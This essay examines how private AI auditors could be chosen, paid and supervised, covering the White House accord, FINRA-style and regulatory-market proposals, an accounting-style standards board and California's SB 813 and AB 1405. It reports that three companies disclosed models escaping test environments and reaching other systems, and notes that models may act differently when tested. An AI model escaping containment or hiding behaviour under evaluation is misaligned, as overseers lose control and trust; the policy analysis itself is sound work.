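Bond-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that issued mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies, which gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. Poor forecasts of house prices were partly responsible, but so was the agencies' wish for more business. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared an agency that issuers paid with one that investors paid. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

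In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings in advance. An issuer could no longer refuse to pay for a disappointing rating, but it could still take its next bond to another agency.

An AI auditor could face the same temptation. Suppose it makes $2 million a year in profit from one developer, and finds that the developer's new model fails a safety test. If it hides the failure, it expects to keep the client for five more years and make $10 million. If it reports the failure, it loses the client. Suppose also that a regulator repeats one audit in five and takes away the licence of any auditor it catches lying. If the licence is worth $40 million to the auditor, lying costs it $8 million on average, which is less than the $10 million it expects to gain. The regulator would have to repeat more than a quarter of the audits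 to make honesty more profitable.

If the regulator assigned the auditors instead, the $10 million would no longer depend on pleasing the developer. The developer could still offer a bribe, but that is a crime and much riskier than hiring a different auditor next year.

### The White House accord

Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, AI companies choose their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. Three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recently disclosed that their models had got out of their test environments and reached other systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

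Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord's signatories promised outside audits but did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies will set the standards themselves at regular meetings, according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*.

Nobody outside a company can punish it for breaking these promises. Eastland explains in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump also expected the companies to end up "policing each other". Rivals have a reason to expose one another's failures, since each could win the other's customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no right to inspect each other.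 When the companies meet to write standards, they also share an interest in making them easy for all of them to pass.

The best argument for the accord is that it needs no new law. Anthropic had METR working inside the company by mid-October, and OpenAI signed up four evaluators a month later, whereas California's register of auditors may not open until the end of 2027. However, both companies had promised to admit evaluators before they signed the accord, so the accord is only partly responsible for these arrangements.

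A frontier AI company may also choose its auditors more carefully than a textile plant in Gujarat, because it has a famous name to protect. METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates, but the accord lets a company replace it with a paid consultant who asks fewer questions. The companies that would do this are the ones that most need a strict auditor, which is a good reason not to rely on self-regulation alone.

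The accord changed the Trump administration's attitude to outside evaluators. Officials had distrusted many of them because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its supporters often favour slowing AI down. Eastland reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

The president also suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory power to enforce the accord, whose promises were still voluntary in early December 2026.

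### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and the US Treasury has been developing a version of the idea. FINRA is a private non-profit that American stockbroking firms generally have to join if they deal with the public. It writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Members' fees pay for most of its work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

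If membership were compulsory, no company could avoid inspection by declining to join. The body could also pay its experts more than a government department can. It would employ its own inspectors, so companies could not choose lenient ones.

FINRA has thousands of member firms, and no single one is essential to its budget, but a similar body for AI might depend on five or six companies for nearly all of its money. If two of them threatened to lobby Congress for lower fees, the body's managers would have to take the threat seriously. A law could reduce this problem by fixing the fees for several years at a time.

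Gadinis's objection to a federal AI agency applies here too, because the Treasury's version would answer to an official the president can dismiss. A body funded by the industry and directed by the White House could end up putting their interests ahead of the public's.

In September 2026, when Gadinis wrote, the Treasury's version was still a plan. Congress would probably have to pass a law before such a body could compel anyone to join.

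### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want private regulators to compete. In what they call a regulatory market, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that falls short.

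Suppose the government decides that AI agents may break into outside systems no more than once per million hours of work. One private regulator might require its clients to run agents on computers with no internet connection. Another might let agents go online but monitor everything they do. If both methods meet the target, companies can choose the cheaper one, and the regulators have a reason to keep inventing better methods. A government agency that wrote a single detailed rule might never have found either method.

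Companies may choose the most lenient regulator, as factories in Gujarat chose lenient auditors. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by withdrawing lax regulators' licences. That can work for accidents that happen often enough to count, but it is much less reliable for catastrophes. If a strict regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lax regulator's clients have a 2% chance, the strict one has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years and the lax one has an 82% chance. The government would probably see two clean records and be unable to tell which regulator was better. It would have to inspect the regulators' methods as well as their results, and to do that it would need many of the experts that a regulatory market is supposed to make unnecessary.

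Dean Ball proposes a voluntary system of private governance in which the government would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would receive some protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, which would give companies a reason to accept oversight. It would also give the private bodies leverage, because a company that lost its certificate would lose the protection too.

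However, the people who bear the cost of this protection have no say in it. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital loses $50 million. If the developer has full immunity, the hospital cannot recover anything from it, even if the certifier did its work badly. Under a weaker version, the court would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care. The hospital could then win only by proving otherwise, which is difficult without the developer's records.

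California considered both versions before adopting a weaker one. In March 2025, state senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, offered immunity to developers certified by a private body (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May it offered only a presumption of reasonable care (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). Under the final law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer can show the audit to the court and the hospital can argue that the auditor missed something.

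### An accounting-style standards board

Gadinis thinks AI companies already have many of the internal procedures they need. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive-use cases since 2019, and in one it refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But companies need an outsider to confirm that they followed their own procedures. California is creating a register of auditors, but Gadinis asks what standard those auditors will use. He wants an independent board to write one standard for frontier AI companies, and auditors to check whether each company meets it.

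His model is the board that writes international accounting standards. Professional accounting bodies set it up in London in 1973 as a committee, which he describes as a club. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the profession separated the board from the industry that paid for it. Board members had to work full-time and give up their ties to accounting firms, and a foundation they did not control paid their salaries. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use these standards.

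This design makes it harder for a company or a president to control the rules. The public authorities can block an unsuitable member, but no single government can rewrite a standard it dislikes. An international board could also save companies from having to follow different rules in California, New York and Europe.

The accounting board took 28 years to become independent, though, and it changed because it wanted something from the SEC. AI companies would need a similar push, perhaps from a large government customer or a market that refused to accept the companies' own standards. AI is also harder to standardise than accounting. Accountants mostly agree on their basic concepts, even if they argue about how to value a building, but AI researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

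Auditors can have a conflict of interest even when the standard is good, because companies that follow accounting standards usually still choose and pay their own auditors. In 2002, after a run of accounting scandals, Congress put American auditors under a private non-profit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates bad work and sets fines. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but that Congress did not require it. Gadinis's standards board would need a similar body to discipline auditors, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that the standards board should also consider who hires them.

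No such board exists for AI yet. The companies could start one without waiting for Congress, which is much of its appeal to Gadinis.

### California's auditors

California has gone furthest in putting private AI auditors under state supervision. SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, became law on 9 September 2026 and treat two groups of auditors differently.

AB 1405 covers anyone who audits the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may do this work. According to Mondaq, they must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not audit their own earlier work. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General. An evaluator such as METR would probably not have to register for research that no company needs for legal compliance.

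SB 813 creates a higher rank, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that convince the state that they know how to assess the risks of AI. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. A developer that wants to hire one can choose which, and can pay it at market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

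That last condition prevents the crudest kind of corruption, but not the kind in the earlier example, where the auditor would have received the same $2 million for this year's work whatever it found. The auditor wanted the next five years of work too, and SB 813 lets the developer hire someone else for that. The law does require the state to consider whether an auditor's financial relationships affect its judgement, so officials could address repeat business when they write the detailed criteria.

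Amendments weakened both laws. The mid-2026 version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write a minimum standard for AI systems and a more demanding safety standard, according to the California Assembly. Amendments in August removed the commission and the standards. The software industry group BSA welcomed this, but still called a separate Californian framework premature. Early drafts of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version lets them take the job as soon as the audit is over, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

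Newsom soon decided that the laws' deadlines in 2028 and 2029 were too late. On 18 September he ordered officials to publish the requirements for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, 2026). He also asked experts whether the state should make frontier AI companies keep a verification organisation on site and have one check the safety documents that SB 53 requires (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

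The experts responded with an 85-page report, published on 18 November. They recommended compulsory independent testing, with the state licensing the testers and revoking the licences of those that lack independence or skill. They also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

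If the state assigned auditors, California would come close to the system that worked in Gujarat, but parts of that system would still be missing. The experts suggested funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, so they seem to expect companies to keep paying those fees. Direct payment can do less harm when a company has to accept the state's auditor, but the company could still delay payment or dispute the bill. If companies paid the same money into a state fund, auditors would not have to negotiate with them.

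State officials can abuse the power to assign auditors too. If the federal officials who distrusted effective altruists had chosen Anthropic's auditor, they might have excluded METR for its ties to effective altruists rather than for the quality of its work. A governor with different politics might exclude a firm that was too close to the industry's donors. Assigning licensed auditors by lottery would remove much of this danger, though officials would still decide who gets a licence. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make it harder for them to refuse one for political reasons.

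The Governor of California announced that Gillian Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the report. She had argued for licensed private regulators for years, so it is unsurprising that the report recommends them. The advice may still be right, but the report is weaker evidence for her idea than an endorsement from people who started out sceptical. The report also departs from the regulatory market in an important way, because the state would assign auditors and companies could no longer choose the one they like best.

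The recommendations were not law in early December, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but it is unclear from this whether he also wants the state to assign auditors. Newsom presented the plan in Washington as "a template" for federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Even without federal help, California's rules would apply to much of the industry, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

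The main designs divide the work as follows. Some details of the proposals are still open, so the table gives the likeliest arrangement.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the standards | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Left open | The companies together | Nobody outside the company |
| FINRA-style body | The body uses its own inspectors | Member companies, through fees | The body, with a federal agency's approval | The body |
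| Regulatory market | The company, from a licensed list | The company | Government sets the goals; private regulators write the rules | Private regulators; the government can withdraw their licences |
| Accounting-style board | The company | The company | An independent board | Regulators and courts, if a law adopts the standard |
| California's 2026 laws | The company, if it wants an audit | The company | The state for auditors; nobody yet for AI models | The state, but only auditors |
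| California's November recommendations | Possibly the state | The company | The state | The state |

### Private auditors under public supervision

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue for a mixed system in which private auditors inspect AI companies and public authorities supervise the auditors. They point out that auditors in older industries routinely use a client's private records, while even the best AI assessments have relied much less on non-public information. They also expect good audits to help the companies, because investors and customers could rely on properly checked safety claims.

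The mixed system would combine the evaluators' expertise with the state's power to compel developers to cooperate. If a law gave licensed auditors a right of entry, the state would not need to hire hundreds of specialists on government salaries, and the auditors would not have to soften their reports to be invited back.

The state would still need to know whether the auditors were any good. In Gujarat, engineering colleges, not the regulator, repeated the auditors' readings. The colleges held a different class of certificate and could not compete to audit the same factories, so they had nothing to gain by pleasing the factories. For AI, a university laboratory or a public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests. Neither could repeat a whole audit, but an auditor would not know in advance which tests they would repeat.

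Private auditors create problems too. A company's secrets must be protected from one more group of people, and a firm that audits one developer may want to sell advice to another. After a serious failure, the auditor and the regulator could also blame each other. A state agency with its own inspectors would be simpler and easier to hold responsible, if it could recruit them. The choice may depend on how many good people a government can hire, which could change if the companies' fees paid for competitive salaries.

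### Where are the citizens?

Ordinary people have almost no role in any of these designs. The White House accord gives them none. The companies pick the auditors, write the standards and appoint the board committees that read the reports. FINRA's board has "public" members from outside the industry, but small investors do not elect them, and an AI version would probably work the same way. Regulators, rather than citizens, oversee the accounting board.

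In a regulatory market, citizens at least choose the politicians who set the goals. A legislature could go further and ask a citizens' assembly how many break-ins or how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, then license private regulators to stay within that limit. Ball's system gives citizens less power, because a private body would write the standards and the public would lose some of its right to sue.

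California comes closest to including citizens, though not by much. Anyone may report a registered auditor for misconduct. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company, and an outsider who hasn't seen the report would rarely know anything was wrong. The right to report misconduct will probably be most useful to the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation for speaking up.

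Under SB 813, officials must set up working groups on standards that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. They may consult consumer groups, trade unions and other civil society organisations "as appropriate", so they could obey the law without ever speaking to one. One amendment could guarantee these groups seats, and another could let them read each audit with the dangerous details removed. They would then have two of the three powers that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended to prevent capture, but not the power to enforce.

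In May 2026 California also invited all its residents to discuss AI through an online programme, Engaged California. Participants most wanted to hold companies responsible for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for where and how people can use AI safely, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). One wanted to make companies "open up their black box". Newsom's office said the results would help guide policy. But the participants chose to take part, so they may not represent the state, and they had no vote on who should audit an AI company or what it must do to pass.
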